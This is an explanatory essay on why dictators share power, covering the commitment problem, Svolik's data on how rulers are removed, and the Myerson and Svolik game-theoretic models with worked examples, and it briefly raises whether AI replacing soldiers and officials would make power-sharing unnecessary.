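# Power-sharing institutions in dictatorships, and whether AI would make them unnecessary

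## Why rulers need allies and why their promises are doubted

Political scientists define a dictatorship as a government whose leader does not hold office through free and competitive elections. The leader may be a general, a king or a party secretary. Many dictators govern through bodies that could obstruct them, such as ruling parties, legislatures, military councils and courts. These bodies are power-sharing institutions when they have rules on membership and decisions, and when the dictator and his allies use them to govern together.

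It is not obvious why a dictator, who answers to no voters, would tolerate a power-sharing institution. One set of explanations, developed since the 2000s by Roger Myerson, Milan Svolik, Carles Boix and others, is that he needs other people to hold power and has to promise them something, but they have good reason not to believe him. An institution that can hurt him if he cheats makes his promises more credible. If that is why these institutions exist, a ruler who no longer needed those people might no longer need the institutions either. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials make this a practical question.

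### Nobody rules alone

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) begins with Bashar al-Asad, who became president of Syria on 17 July 2000. Bashar had trained as an eye doctor in Damascus and London. He came home to a military academy only after a car accident in 1994 killed his older brother, whom their father, President Hafez al-Asad, had groomed as his successor. Hafez then lined up his old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and officials of the ruling Baath Party behind Bashar's succession, and Bashar inherited their support. Svolik calls such a group a ruling coalition, meaning the people who support a ruler and, together with him, hold enough power to keep the regime in place.

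Almost every ruler depends on a group like this because other people have to command the garrison, collect the taxes and run the ministries, and any of them can refuse. Romania in December 1989 shows how much a refusal can matter. A rally of roughly 100,000 people in Bucharest turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu, who first promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to clear the crowd. When the protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Ceaușescu was arrested within three days, and he and his wife were executed by firing squad after a summary trial.

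### The commitment problem

A ruler who is recruiting allies can offer them mostly future rewards, such as a ministry or a cut of the oil revenue once his rival is in prison. Suppose he faces a challenger and needs one officer's troops. Keeping office is worth 10 to him and losing it 0. Fighting is worth −2 to the officer because of the danger and trouble. The ruler promises to transfer 5 to him after the victory. If both do as agreed, the ruler ends up with 10 − 5 = 5 and the officer with 5 − 2 = 3. Both would end up with 0 if the officer stayed in barracks, so the deal leaves both better off.

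The ruler decides whether to pay the officer after the victory, when he already has what he wanted. Paying leaves him with 5, keeping the money leaves him with 10, and no judge can make him pay, so he keeps it. The officer can foresee this before he commits any soldiers. He expects a payoff of −2 from helping, so he stays in barracks and the ruler falls. Raising the offer to 8 does not help, because a larger promise gives the ruler more to gain by breaking it.

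This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because its maker will gain by breaking it later and no outside authority can enforce it. The ruler suffers at least as much as the officer does. He loses his office because he is free to cheat, and he would gladly give up that freedom if he could do so convincingly.

Repeating the bargain makes the ruler's promise more credible, up to a point. Suppose a new challenger appears every year, and the officer will never again fight for a ruler who has cheated him. A ruler who cheats now gets 10 once and nothing afterwards, while a ruler who pays gets 5 every year. If the ruler values a gain next year at a fraction *d* of the same gain today, the yearly 5s are worth 5/(1 − *d*) in total, which is at least 10 whenever *d* is one half or more. A reasonably patient ruler therefore pays. The bargain is then self-enforcing, because each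 side does better by keeping it, given what the other would do after a breach.

That result depends on the ruler needing this particular officer again. If he can cheat one officer and hire another who has not heard about it, or does not care, he loses nothing by cheating, however patient he is. The replacement can work this out too, so he will not fight either, and the bargain fails as it did in the one-year case. Whether the ruler keeps his promises therefore depends heavily on what the allies know about each other's treatment and what they would do about it, which is why Myerson's model has the ruler gather them in a court.

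Doubt about a ruler's promises also affects whether his allies stay loyal. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, describes allies as choosing between investing in the regime's existing institutions and joining a conspiracy against it. She argues that a ruler who cannot commit to not abusing loyal allies is in permanent danger from both his own elite and outside rivals.

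### No judge, and violence in the last resort

Ordinary business partners face the same temptation to take the goods and not pay, but they mostly get by because courts can enforce their agreements. Svolik bases his account of authoritarian politics on two premises. The first is that in a dictatorship no independent authority can enforce agreements among the ruler, his allies and the people who do the repressing. The second is that violence is the "ever-present and ultimate arbiter of conflicts".

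The first premise is almost true by definition, because a ruler whom another authority could overrule would hardly be a dictator. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that an authority able to guarantee the division of the spoils would itself be a check on the ruler's power.

There are partial exceptions. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) note in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a review of research on the subject, that courts in plainly authoritarian regimes sometimes rule against the executive. The ruler could ignore the judgment or abolish the court, but he would lose some of the investment and legitimacy that an appearance of legality brings. Their clearest case of outside enforcement is the American South from the 1890s to the 1960s, where the Democratic Party ran state governments through voter suppression and coercion. Those governments were still subject to a federal constitution, and when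 the Supreme Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944, defying the ruling would have done them too much harm. The example supports Svolik's premise more than it weakens it, because the enforcer was a higher government, and the ruler of a sovereign state has none above him.

No judge can enforce a ruler's promises, so an ally's claim on the ruler is worth about as much as the harm the ally could do if the ruler ignored it. Svolik argues that only the threat of replacement effectively deters a ruler from ignoring such claims. He calls an attempt to carry out that threat an "allies' rebellion," after the right of baronial rebellion in Magna Carta.

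### Who removes rulers

If this picture is right, rulers should lose power mainly to people close to them. News coverage of crowds in the capital's main square suggests otherwise, and much scholarship has also treated the struggle between rulers and the population as the main one. To check, Svolik examined all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means. He could clearly establish how 303 of them lost power.

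| How the ruler lost office | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup (removal by regime insiders) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik defines a coup as the forced removal of a ruler by any regime insider, whether or not the army takes part. His count therefore includes the overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah by officers in Ghana in 1966, but also Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's removal of his predecessor in Tunisia in 1987. Readers who think of coups as military takeovers will find the number surprisingly high, partly because the definition is so broad.

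Svolik also left out every exit that followed a natural death or a constitutional procedure, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession, because he wanted cases in which the ruler most plausibly went against his will. When a king dies and his son takes over, an insider has replaced him but nobody has rebelled, so counting such cases would have inflated the insiders' total. The 68 per cent is therefore a share of forced exits, not of all exits, since many dictators die in office or hand over power by the rules.

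Coups still outnumber every other kind of exit when Svolik excludes rulers who lasted less than a year, so short-lived juntas do not explain the result. A more serious limitation is that his data stop before the Arab uprisings of 2011. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* covers exits from 1950 to 2012 and reports that revolts had become more common, though insiders still removed more rulers than revolts did. That comparison also defines insider removal broadly, counting both coups and other decisions elites made behind closed doors.

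The categories are also less distinct than the table suggests. Ceaușescu's fall counts as a popular uprising, but the uprising succeeded after the army stopped obeying him. If anything, cases like his mean that the table understates how much rulers depend on the people around them. The count also can't establish motive. An officer may depose a ruler because the ruler cheated him or simply because he wants power himself, and both cases are recorded as coups. The figures are therefore good evidence that allies are dangerous, but the claim that broken or doubted promises make them dangerous needs other support.

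### Sharing power and handing out spoils

Rulers reward their supporters all the time, but Meng and colleagues count a deal as power-sharing only if it shares spoils and also shifts power between the parties, so that going back on the deal would hurt the ruler. They think Svolik's use of the term for agreements about dividing the spoils of joint rule is too loose. A deal that only shares spoils is a pure spoils transfer, which gives its recipients no means of punishing the ruler if he stops paying.

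Cabinet posts show why the second condition matters. In many dictatorships, ministers receive high salaries, cars, houses and government contracts to pass on to relatives and supporters. A defence minister also oversees the appointment and mobilisation of the armed forces and deals directly with the senior officers who command troops. Unlike a tourism minister with the same privileges, he can credibly threaten a coup if the ruler tries to take them away.

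Force is one way to make a ruler keep a deal. The other is for the ruler to hand over some control of decisions, which then takes effort to regain. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Parliament voted budgets that lasted one year and did not renew automatically, so the Crown could not finance the government without its cooperation. Members of Parliament could therefore have a say over the money without organising a revolt each time.

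Some well-known theories of dictatorship contain only the weaker kind of deal. In the selectorate model of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, the selectorate is the set of people with a say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support a leader needs. The incumbent and a challenger compete by offering a mixture of private goods for coalition members and public goods for everyone. If the incumbent wins, he faces a new, randomly drawn challenger in the next round. As Meng and colleagues point out, nothing he provides in one round limits what he may do in the next, and coalition members gain no leverage to stop him from replacing them. The model also assumes that the winner delivers what he offered within the round, so it leaves out the officer's worry about payment after the battle.

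The standard real-world example is the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, such as Saudi Arabia, where citizens receive well-paid public-sector jobs and in return do without political organisation. The jobs may be worth a great deal, but they do not give citizens a vote on the budget or command of a brigade. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, treats higher public wages and subsidies as temporary concessions of this sort, and cites the Saudi government's response to protest in 2011. He adds that public employment and housing can make people more dependent on the state.

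Transfers alone can be enough to keep a regime going. In the models that Paine builds on, whether they are enough depends on how often the other side can mobilise against the ruler. A group that can do so nearly every year can demand payment nearly every year, and has little need of a guarantee. If a group can mobilise only once a decade, it should expect one year of generous payment followed by nine of little or none, because the ruler cannot commit to paying once the danger has passed. Such a group has reason to turn down the money and insist on a permanent share of power while it still can.

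### How common the institutions are

Most dictatorships have a ruling party and a legislature. Meng and colleagues averaged several datasets on the world's authoritarian regimes for 1945–1989 and for the period since 1990. A ruling party existed in 68 per cent of cases in both periods, while the share with a legislature rose from 78 to 92 per cent. In each period, fewer than half had constitutional limits on the ruler's term.

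These percentages record only whether a body or rule exists. A country with a single legislative chamber counts as having a legislature, whether that chamber controls the budget or merely approves the ruler's decisions. By Meng and colleagues' own definition, many of the institutions they counted may share no power. A ruler can pack a legislature with lackeys or dismiss the party's leaders, and he faces few consequences where institutions are weak. Meng and colleagues report that a party founded by the incumbent president is typically his personal instrument, while one that existed before the regime took power tends to have its own base of support.

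Term limits are a useful check because a breach is easy to see. The legal scholars Dixon and Landau cite research by Mila Versteeg and co-authors finding that presidents since 2000 have tried to evade their limits in roughly a quarter of cases and succeeded about two-thirds of the time, or in around one case in six overall. Presidents usually use a formal constitutional amendment, though some get a court to reinterpret the limit or strike it out. The research covers presidents in general, so the rate among dictators could well be higher.

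*The Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset* rates on a single scale how much real influence a legislature had over policy and state resources, rather than just recording whether one existed. It covers 6,814 country-years from 1946 to 2023, in both hybrid and fully authoritarian regimes. Because nobody can observe that influence directly, a statistical model infers it from other indicators, and each estimate has its own margin of uncertainty.

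## Myerson's model of a court that can remove its leader

If a ruler can cheat one officer and hire another who has not heard about it, he has no reason to pay either of them. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Myerson (2008) examines what changes when the officers talk to each other. He argues that a contender for power should want his supporters to be able to remove him, because under fairly general conditions nobody will fight for him otherwise. They would remove him through a prince's court or council where the main supporters meet regularly, rather than a court of law.

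### Captains, battles and the lowest wage

The model is set on an island where the ruler collects a steady income of *R* a year from taxes and rents and can spend it as he likes. Challengers arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, so the average wait for the next one is 1/*a* years. Each challenger fights a battle with the ruler, and the winner rules until the next challenger arrives.

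Each side's chances depend on how many captains it has. A captain is a supporter who brings a military unit to the battle, though Myerson notes that he could just as well be a precinct captain who delivers votes. A leader with *n* captains defeats a rival with *m* captains with probability

*p* = *n*ˢ / (*n*ˢ + *m*ˢ)

where *s* measures how much numbers matter. Equal forces always have an even chance. A leader with twice as many captains as his rival wins 67 per cent of the time if *s* is 1, and 74 per cent if *s* is 1.5.

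A captain who fights bears a cost *c* at the time of the battle and is paid only afterwards. If his leader wins, the leader owes him an income of *y* a year for as long as the leader stays in power. A captain who stays at home bears no cost and earns nothing. Everyone discounts future income at a rate of *d* a year.

An income of *y* a year that stops when the next challenger arrives is worth *y*/(*d* + *a*) today. Both rates appear because a later payment is worth less than an immediate one, and because a challenger may arrive before it falls due. At the lowest wage that will bring a captain to the battlefield, he expects only to break even on later battles too, so the income up to the next one is all he stands to gain. He collects it only if his side wins, which means that he will fight if

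*p* × *y*/(*d* + *a*) ≥ *c*, or in other words *y* ≥ *c*(*d* + *a*)/*p*.

A captain will fight for a lower wage when his side is more likely to win. Captains in a large force will therefore accept less than captains in a small one, provided they believe that the force really is large.

In Myerson's numerical example, *R* = 90, *d* = 0.05, *a* = 0.2, *c* = 5 and *s* = 1.5, so a challenger arrives every five years on average. If each side has 30 captains, each has a one-half chance of winning, and the lowest wage is 5 × 0.25/0.5 = 2.5. Thirty captains then cost the ruler 75 a year, or 83 per cent of his revenue, and leave him 15.

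If he keeps paying, his income of 15 a year until the next challenger arrives is worth 15/0.25 = 60. He then has an even chance of surviving into another identical period, which he discounts by *a*/(*d* + *a*) = 0.8 because it lies in the future. The value *V* of his position is therefore 60 + 0.8 × 0.5 × *V*, which gives *V* = 100.

If the ruler stops paying his captains and nobody can remove him before the next battle, he keeps the whole 90 a year until that battle, which he is certain to lose because he has no captains left. This is worth 90/0.25 = 360 to him. A ruler who keeps paying his captains gets less than a third of that.

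### What the captains know about each other

Myerson calls a ruler absolute if each captain can see only how the ruler treats him personally. A captain whom the ruler cheats will stop fighting for him, but the rest carry on as before. If an absolute ruler with 30 captains quietly stops paying one of them, he saves 2.5 a year, his chance of winning the next battle falls from 50 per cent to 48.7 per cent, and the value of his position rises from 100 to about 115. If he stops paying ten of them, the value rises to about 223. The captains can work this out before they enlist, so they won't believe that the ruler will keep a force of 30, and they won't fight for the wages that a force of 30 would justify.

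Even this assumes that a dishonest ruler can't easily find new captains. If replacing them cost him nothing, he would never pay anyone, so in Myerson's model the absolute ruler wins over each recruit with an advance of *y*/*a*, or five years' pay at a wage of 2.5. Paying the advance helps the ruler because it shows the recruit that the ruler has not hired more people than he means to keep.

A court lets the captains find out how the ruler treats each of them. If he cheats one, the others hear about it, perhaps only because a courtier fails to appear. They have reason to care even though they are still being paid, because two patterns of behaviour can each sustain themselves. In one, the captains expect to be paid and therefore fight, and the ruler pays them because he needs them to fight. In the other, they expect nothing and stay at home, and the ruler has no reason to pay people who won't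 fight for him. Game theorists call each pattern an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by departing from it alone.

A complaint at court can move everyone from the first pattern to the second. If a captain expects the others to stay at home, he should stay at home too, since a ruler with almost no army will lose the battle and pay nobody. A ruler who cheats one captain therefore loses the support of all of them. He can no longer cut his payroll by cheating captains one at a time, so if he cheats anyone, he may as well cheat everyone.

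Captains also have no reason to invent grievances. In the example, a captain in good standing has a position worth 2.5/0.25 = 10, and he would lose it if the court stopped trusting the ruler. He gains from complaining only after the ruler has taken his position away.

A weak court can only withhold support when the next challenger arrives. Until then, a ruler who cheats keeps all the revenue, so cheating everyone is still worth 360 to him, compared with 100 for keeping his promises. Myerson shows that a ruler with a weak court can credibly pay out at most *pa*/(*d* + *a*) of his revenue. At even odds in the example, this is 40 per cent, less than half of what thirty captains cost.

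With a strong court, a general loss of confidence immediately leads to a challenge that removes the ruler. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, so he will pay as long as ruling honestly has any value to him.

| Kind of ruler | What happens if he cheats one captain | Value to him of cheating everyone | Rival force above which he can recruit nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | That captain stops fighting | 360 | about 12 captains |
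| With a weak court | All captains desert him at the next challenge | 360 | about 16 captains |
| With a strong court | The court removes him immediately | 0 | about 38 captains |

Myerson thinks the strong court is the more natural assumption, because a rival would be unlikely to wait years when everybody at court knows that the ruler has no defenders. This assumption about challengers seems reasonable, but he does not derive it. He also does not explain how the captains agree on a replacement or whether they are strong enough to install him. Boix and Svolik object that beliefs alone cannot decide the outcome of a rebellion.

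### Why a contender would want to be removable

A strong court hurts a ruler already in office because it deprives him of the option of cheating his captains, which is worth 360. But a contender who has not yet won is better off with one. With a strong court and 30 captains, he has an even chance of winning a position worth 100, so his prospects before the battle are worth 50. If he has only a weak court, the captains see that he would get 360 by cheating them and only 100 by keeping his promises, so they stay at home, expecting to be cheated. He then has no chance of winning, and the freedom to cheat is worth nothing to him.

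This comparison takes for granted that his rival has 30 captains. Against a much smaller force he could manage with a weak court or none. But small forces don't last in the model, because every contender facing one wants to bring a larger one. If rivals have 16 captains, for instance, a leader with a weak court would like to raise about 29. Contenders stop outbidding each other when both sides reach

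*m* = *Rs* / [*c*(4*d* + 2*a* + *sa*)]

which comes to 30 in the example. Myerson calls this a negotiation-proof equilibrium, since neither leader would want to renegotiate the size of his coalition just before a battle. He proves that whenever *s* is above roughly 0.76, this force is too large for an absolute ruler or one with a weak court to recruit anyone against it. The result covers much more than his chosen numbers, because an *s* below 1 would mean that forces lose effectiveness as they grow, which he considers unrealistic for most battlefields.

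Before the battle, the ruler wants thirty captains who believe he will keep all thirty. Once he has won, he would rather cut the force to about 23, because his position would then be worth 108.6 instead of 100, even at the higher wages those captains would demand. He needs the court to keep him from making that cut.

If the captains can depose their leader, nothing obvious stops them from demanding more than the minimum share that will make them fight. Myerson considers the extreme case of an oligarchy, in which the members split the revenue equally and there is effectively no leader. This arrangement benefits the members but weakens the state, because every recruit costs the existing members a full share and they therefore prefer to keep the group small. When all contenders are oligarchies, they settle at 18 members instead of 30. Against a single leader with 30 captains, an oligarchy would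 stop at 22 members and win less than 40% of its battles.

### Personal constitutions

Myerson uses the term "personal constitution" for the rules that a ruler must follow to keep his supporters' trust. These rules need not be written down, and they protect only people the court regards as its own. If a ruler robs someone the courtiers consider an outsider, they need not conclude that he will rob them too. But they do have to watch whom he recruits, so that he can't replace them.

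What counts as a breach depends on what the courtiers expect. If a ruler professed loyalty to a written constitution while building his following and then violates it, his supporters may wonder which other promises he will break, even though none of them has lost money. According to Myerson, this is how a written constitution can restrain a powerful leader. It also suggests why new democracies are fragile. Their leaders may have gained supporters through private violence or by diverting public funds, and those supporters will not be shocked if the leaders keep doing so.

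His later work restates the idea with little change. In *Toward a theory of leadership and state building*, Myerson (2011) describes the expectations between leaders and their supporters as the fundamental political laws, on which the enforcement of other constitutional laws may rest. In *How to Defend Democracy in America*, Myerson (2026) extends the idea to voters. He argues that a national leader would fear to break constitutional limits if doing so cost him the trust of his political base. In his view, Donald Trump's second term took a different course from his first after Trump had obstructed a constitutional duty of Congress and still won re-election. Millions of voters can't meet to compare grievances, but in the 2008 paper Myerson treats campaigns and elections as an extended court. He adds that a democratic leader still depends on an inner circle small enough to monitor him.

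Expectations also determine who becomes a leader. Against a rival with 30 captains, a contender with fewer than about six could not afford the wages they would want even if he gave them all the island's revenue, so no captain wants to be one of the first five. The same man might therefore attract thirty followers or none, depending on what each captain thinks the others will do, and something as arbitrary as birth may determine which happens. Myerson cites the Roman historian Tacitus, who reported that Germanic warriors would serve a mere boy if he had inherited a position of leadership.

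Myerson uses a similar argument to explain how the ruler can collect *R* in peacetime without his captains' help. Suppose two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If only one claims the crop, he gains *r*, but if both claim it, they fight and each loses *k*. If both believe that the ruler decides who gets the crop, the one he names will claim it and the other will give way, since he would lose *k* by fighting. The ruler can then charge up to *r* for naming the winner, without needing soldiers. Myerson takes the idea from David Hume, who held that governments rest on common recognition, and from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate.

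The weak court's poor record depends a good deal on the assumption that revenue continues when the captains stop working. If it stopped, their refusal to work would hurt the ruler immediately, and he would gain less by cheating them. Real rulers need tax collectors and governors on most days, and Myerson has modelled such officials separately.

### Governors and the ruler's debts

*Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (Myerson 2015) models provincial governors who can take bribes in secret or rebel openly. In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Myerson illustrated the model with numbers. A corrupt governor gains 1 a year. The ruler can see crises but not bribes, and crises occur on average once every ten years under an honest governor and three times as often under a corrupt one. Corruption therefore adds 0.2 crises a year, so to make it unprofitable,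 each crisis must reduce the governor's future rewards by 1/0.2 = 5. Rebelling, or looting the province and running away, is also worth 5. The ruler must therefore owe the governor at least 10 before a crisis, so that after losing 5 she is still owed as much as she could gain by rebelling.

The ruler spends least by paying the governor as late as possible, because a reward she has already spent no longer motivates her. In the example, he pays her nothing until his debt reaches 25, the most she would trust him to owe. The more his officials trust him, the less he expects to spend on keeping them honest. In his lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Myerson compared such a ruler to a banker whose debts people accept as a reward for their service.

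A debt also gives the ruler a reason to find fault with good officials, because dismissing a governor cancels what he owes her and lets him sell her post to somebody else. Myerson concludes that a ruler's decisions to dismiss high officials need institutional monitoring. His historical model is the English Exchequer of around 1180, where the king's treasurer dealt with the county sheriffs across a chequered table while some of the most important men in the kingdom watched. He also mentions the Duc de Saint-Simon's account of Louis XIV, who kept scheming to push aside senior aristocrats. His dynasty owed them a great deal because they had served his father or grandfather.

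The governors' model is less satisfying than the captains' model because it assumes the limit on what a ruler can credibly promise, a ceiling of 25. In the 2008 captains' model, that limit followed from the ruler's own incentives. Myerson said at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that he ought to have made the ruler a decision-maker who could cheat, but that he had found this too hard. The governors' model therefore shows what a ruler can do once his officials trust him, but the captains' model is still needed to explain why they trust him.

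Myerson (2024) combines the two arguments in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*. A governor far from the capital can rely on the ruler's promises of future reward if he has friends at court, because high officials whose trust the ruler needs will then hear about it if the ruler wrongly dismisses him. Officials scattered across an empire can't meet often, so they keep up these connections by letter, which is one reason strong states have needed literate officials.

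### War and political rights

If rulers grant their captains protection because they need them to fight, rulers who need larger armies should extend it to more people. Myerson follows the political writer Bertrand de Jouvenel in arguing that military competition often spread political rights, from ancient Greece to modern Europe. People who cannot enforce a claim to future rewards have little reason to make sacrifices for a regime, so states that needed more soldiers had to earn the trust of more people.

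Myerson later made a similar argument about villages. A village that expected raids from its neighbours had reason to offer full citizenship to every resident who helped defend it, including recent arrivals with no claim to land. When a larger state imposed peace on the region, the old families no longer needed the newcomers for defence, and the newcomers' descendants could become a permanent landless underclass.

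The formulas of the 2008 model support part of this. Coalitions grow when numbers count for more in battle. In the example, raising *s* from 1 to 1.5 increases each side's force from 22.5 captains to 30. Oligarchies behave much like the villages. When challengers come less often than once every twenty years, the members always want a smaller group than their rivals have, so groups shrink until no force is left. A challenge every ten years is enough to sustain a group of 20.

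But more frequent war can also shrink the coalition. For a single leader with a strong court, going from one challenge every ten years to one every five reduces the equilibrium force from about 49 captains to 30, because captains who have to fight more often want higher pay. In this model, people outside the elite benefit from a kind of warfare in which large numbers win. Extending the coalition from thirty captains to the citizenship of a whole population is a much larger step, for which Myerson relies on historical examples rather than on the model.

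### Stalin and Ivan the Terrible

Ivan the Terrible and Joseph Stalin killed many of their own courtiers and held power until they died. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ruler depends on his court's trust. Myerson replies that a tyrant who spreads enough suspicion can keep his supporters from acting together, so that his regime works like the model's absolute monarchy. Such regimes should be weak in a crisis, when they need people to take risks willingly. A leader whom people expected to become a tyrant could not have recruited anyone to help him rise to power. These tyrannies must therefore be exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged the leader. Myerson considers the secure privileges of the Soviet party elite after Stalin's death closer to the normal pattern.

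Stalin's career fits the claim about misjudgment fairly well. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev sided with him against Leon Trotsky in the early 1920s, and Stalin had them both shot in 1936. They would presumably have chosen differently if they had known. The claim about weakness fits less well, since the Soviet Union defeated a German invasion. One could answer that a captain in the model loses nothing by staying at home, while Soviet officers facing the Germans and their own secret police had a great deal to lose by not fighting, whether or not they trusted Stalin's promises.

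Ivan is a harder case for Myerson because he never had to recruit supporters to gain power. He inherited the throne of Moscow in 1533 at the age of three, and rival families of boyars, the high nobility, governed in his name. After his coronation as tsar in 1547, he ruled with a circle of advisers for about thirteen years. In December 1564 he left Moscow and announced that he was abdicating. The boyars, divided between his camp and the capital and afraid of the Moscow crowds, sent envoys to beg him to return. He agreed on condition that he could execute traitors and confiscate their land without interference from the boyar council or the church.

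The boyars could see what they were giving up, since Ivan had spelled it out. They seem to have failed more at acting together than at foreseeing the danger, which fits the first half of Myerson's reply better than the second. The men who joined Ivan's new force of guards, the oprichniki, are better examples of misjudgment. Aleksei Basmanov and Afanasy Viazemsky oversaw its recruitment, and both died in prison after Ivan turned on them.

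There is also some evidence that Ivan's methods weakened him. When Crimean Tatars burned Moscow in 1571, the oprichniki put up no serious resistance, and he abolished the arrangement the following year. Historians disagree about why, and some think he had achieved his aim of weakening the great families. He still stayed on the throne for another twelve years.

Anyone can say after the event that a tyrant's first supporters misjudged him, so the claim needs separate evidence of what they expected at the time. Reasonable people might also back a leader they do not fully trust, and some of them would be unlucky. Suppose the captains in Myerson's example see a one-in-ten chance that the ruler will never pay them. They would ask for about 2.7 a year instead of 2.5, and he could still afford thirty of them. The wage bill would exceed his revenue only if they put the risk above one in four. The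 model does rule out a leader whom nearly everyone expects to cheat.

Myerson's argument also requires that every regime will eventually need people who choose to fight for it, and replacing captains with machines might remove that need. But Ivan's reign suggests a problem that doesn't depend on new technology, which is that a ruler may grow stronger against his court over time. His advisers had worked with him for more than a decade before the terror began, so an ally who trusted him in 1547 might have been right to do so for years. In the model, surviving more challenges doesn't strengthen a ruler against his court, and his captains can remove him as easily in his thirtieth year as in his first.

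## Svolik's model of how a ruler escapes his allies

Svolik's model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), unlike Myerson's, lets the balance of power between a ruler and his allies change over time. The ruler can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. If he succeeds often enough, they can no longer remove him.

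### Why allies let a power grab pass

A power grab is any move that shifts control from the allies to the ruler against the terms they agreed on. The ruler might put a relative in command of the capital's garrison, or route oil revenue through a fund that only he can see. His allies have imperfect information about such moves. They may hear that he has dismissed a general without knowing whether the general was incompetent, as the ruler says, or was the one man likely to resist him. If they suspect a power grab, they can attempt a coup, but it may fail, and people who join failed coups are often killed.

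An example with invented numbers shows how this uncertainty can keep an ally loyal. Suppose his position is worth 10 to him if the ruler is keeping the bargain and 4 if the ruler has broken it. A successful coup would leave him with 9, because the fighting destroys something, and a failed one would leave him with 0. If coups succeed 60 per cent of the time, rebelling is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. An ally who is certain that the ruler has broken the bargain should therefore rebel, since doing nothing is worth only 4. But an ally who is only 70 per cent sure can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 from doing nothing, so he stays loyal even though he thinks the ruler has probably cheated him.

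If the ruler did cheat, he is now stronger, and the next coup is less likely to succeed. The allies then need better evidence before they act, as the table shows with the other values held fixed.

| Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of rebelling | How sure an ally must be before he rebels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.4 | 77% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 92% |
| 40% | 3.6 | He does not rebel even if he is certain |

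In the first two rows, the ruler is what Svolik calls a contested autocrat, because his allies can still credibly threaten to remove him. In the last row, he is an established autocrat, who no longer needs to hide anything because his allies would put up with an open breach.

Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, attribute the ruler's success in the 2009 model to a combination of imperfect information and commitment problems. The allies would have less to fear from one power grab if someone could hold the ruler to a promise to stop there, but nobody can, and each success makes his next attempt safer.

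### The odds of getting through

Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler must make three successive power grabs before his allies can no longer remove him, and that each has an even chance of provoking a successful coup. He survives all three with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Out of 800 such rulers, coups would remove 400 at the first attempt, 200 at the second and 100 at the third, leaving 100 established autocrats.

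Most rulers ought to find those odds unattractive. If we ignore any gains along the way, a ruler who has not yet started would have to value personal autocracy at more than eight times his present position for the attempt to be worthwhile. After two successes, he would only have to value it at more than twice the position he holds by then. His allies should therefore trust his restraint least when he is one step from autocracy, which is also when they have the least power left to stop him.

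The ruler's chances also depend on how often the allies react. If they rebel after every power grab and 60 per cent of coups succeed, only about 6 per cent of rulers survive three attempts. If they miss or excuse half of the grabs, the risk per attempt drops to 30 per cent and about a third of rulers survive all three. Better information can thus protect the allies even if their military strength stays the same, which is why Boix and Svolik later became interested in councils that make power grabs visible.

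### Who becomes an established autocrat, and how he leaves

The model implies that personal autocracy should be rare, because most rulers who attempt it fail or give up. It should also occur in every type of dictatorship. Generals, party secretaries and kings all have allies who can't see everything the ruler does and have no outside authority to appeal to, so occasionally one of these rulers will succeed.

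In the chapter *And Then There Was One!*, Svolik (2012) quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk's view that supreme power in the Soviet Union took only two forms, oligarchy and dictatorship, and that dictatorship existed only under Stalin. If that is right, Stalin's power was personal, and his successors did not inherit it with the office. In the model's terms, a new ruler starts out as a contested autocrat, even when he succeeds an established one.

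A second prediction is that the risk of a coup falls with time in office. Some of the rulers who last ten or fifteen years have become established, and their allies no longer pose a threat. These rulers can be expected to leave office through death, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion. Svolik cites Saddam Hussein, who established a personal autocracy and kept it for decades until the American-led invasion of 2003 removed him. Francisco Franco died in office in Spain in 1975, and Ben Ali fled an uprising in Tunisia in 2011 after 23 years in power.

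Habib Bourguiba, Ben Ali's predecessor, fits the model less well. He had led Tunisia for three decades when Ben Ali, his prime minister, had doctors declare him unfit to govern in 1987. Similarly, Robert Mugabe had ruled Zimbabwe for 37 years when the army forced him out in 2017. Bourguiba was 84 and Mugabe 93, and allies who expect a ruler to die soon have to think about who comes next. They may have more to gain from a coup than they once did, and an ailing ruler's guards may have less reason to fight for him. An established autocrat might therefore become contested again in old age.

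If we infer from their overthrow that neither man was ever fully established, no coup could ever count against the theory. To test it fairly, a researcher would have to judge whether a ruler was established before knowing how he left office, for instance by checking who controlled promotions in the army and the secret police.

### What the length of reigns can show

The evidence in Svolik's 2009 article is about how long dictators stay in power. He argues that his theory explains why this varies so much and why the concentration of power changes over time. In his model, the same process produces a dangerous early period and a few very long reigns. It would be hard to explain a reign as long as Saddam Hussein's if every ruler faced the same steady risk of a coup, or to explain how many dictators fall to coups if they were generally secure.

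That supports the model, though a falling risk of coups would not by itself show that rulers gain power over their allies. The average risk would also fall if some rulers were stronger than others from the start. Suppose half of all new rulers are weak, with a 50 per cent chance of falling to a coup each year, and half are strong, with a 5 per cent chance, and that these chances never change. In the first year the average risk is 27.5 per cent. By the fifth year, coups have removed most of the weak rulers, and the average risk among those who remain is about 8 per cent. A researcher who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that rulers had been consolidating power.

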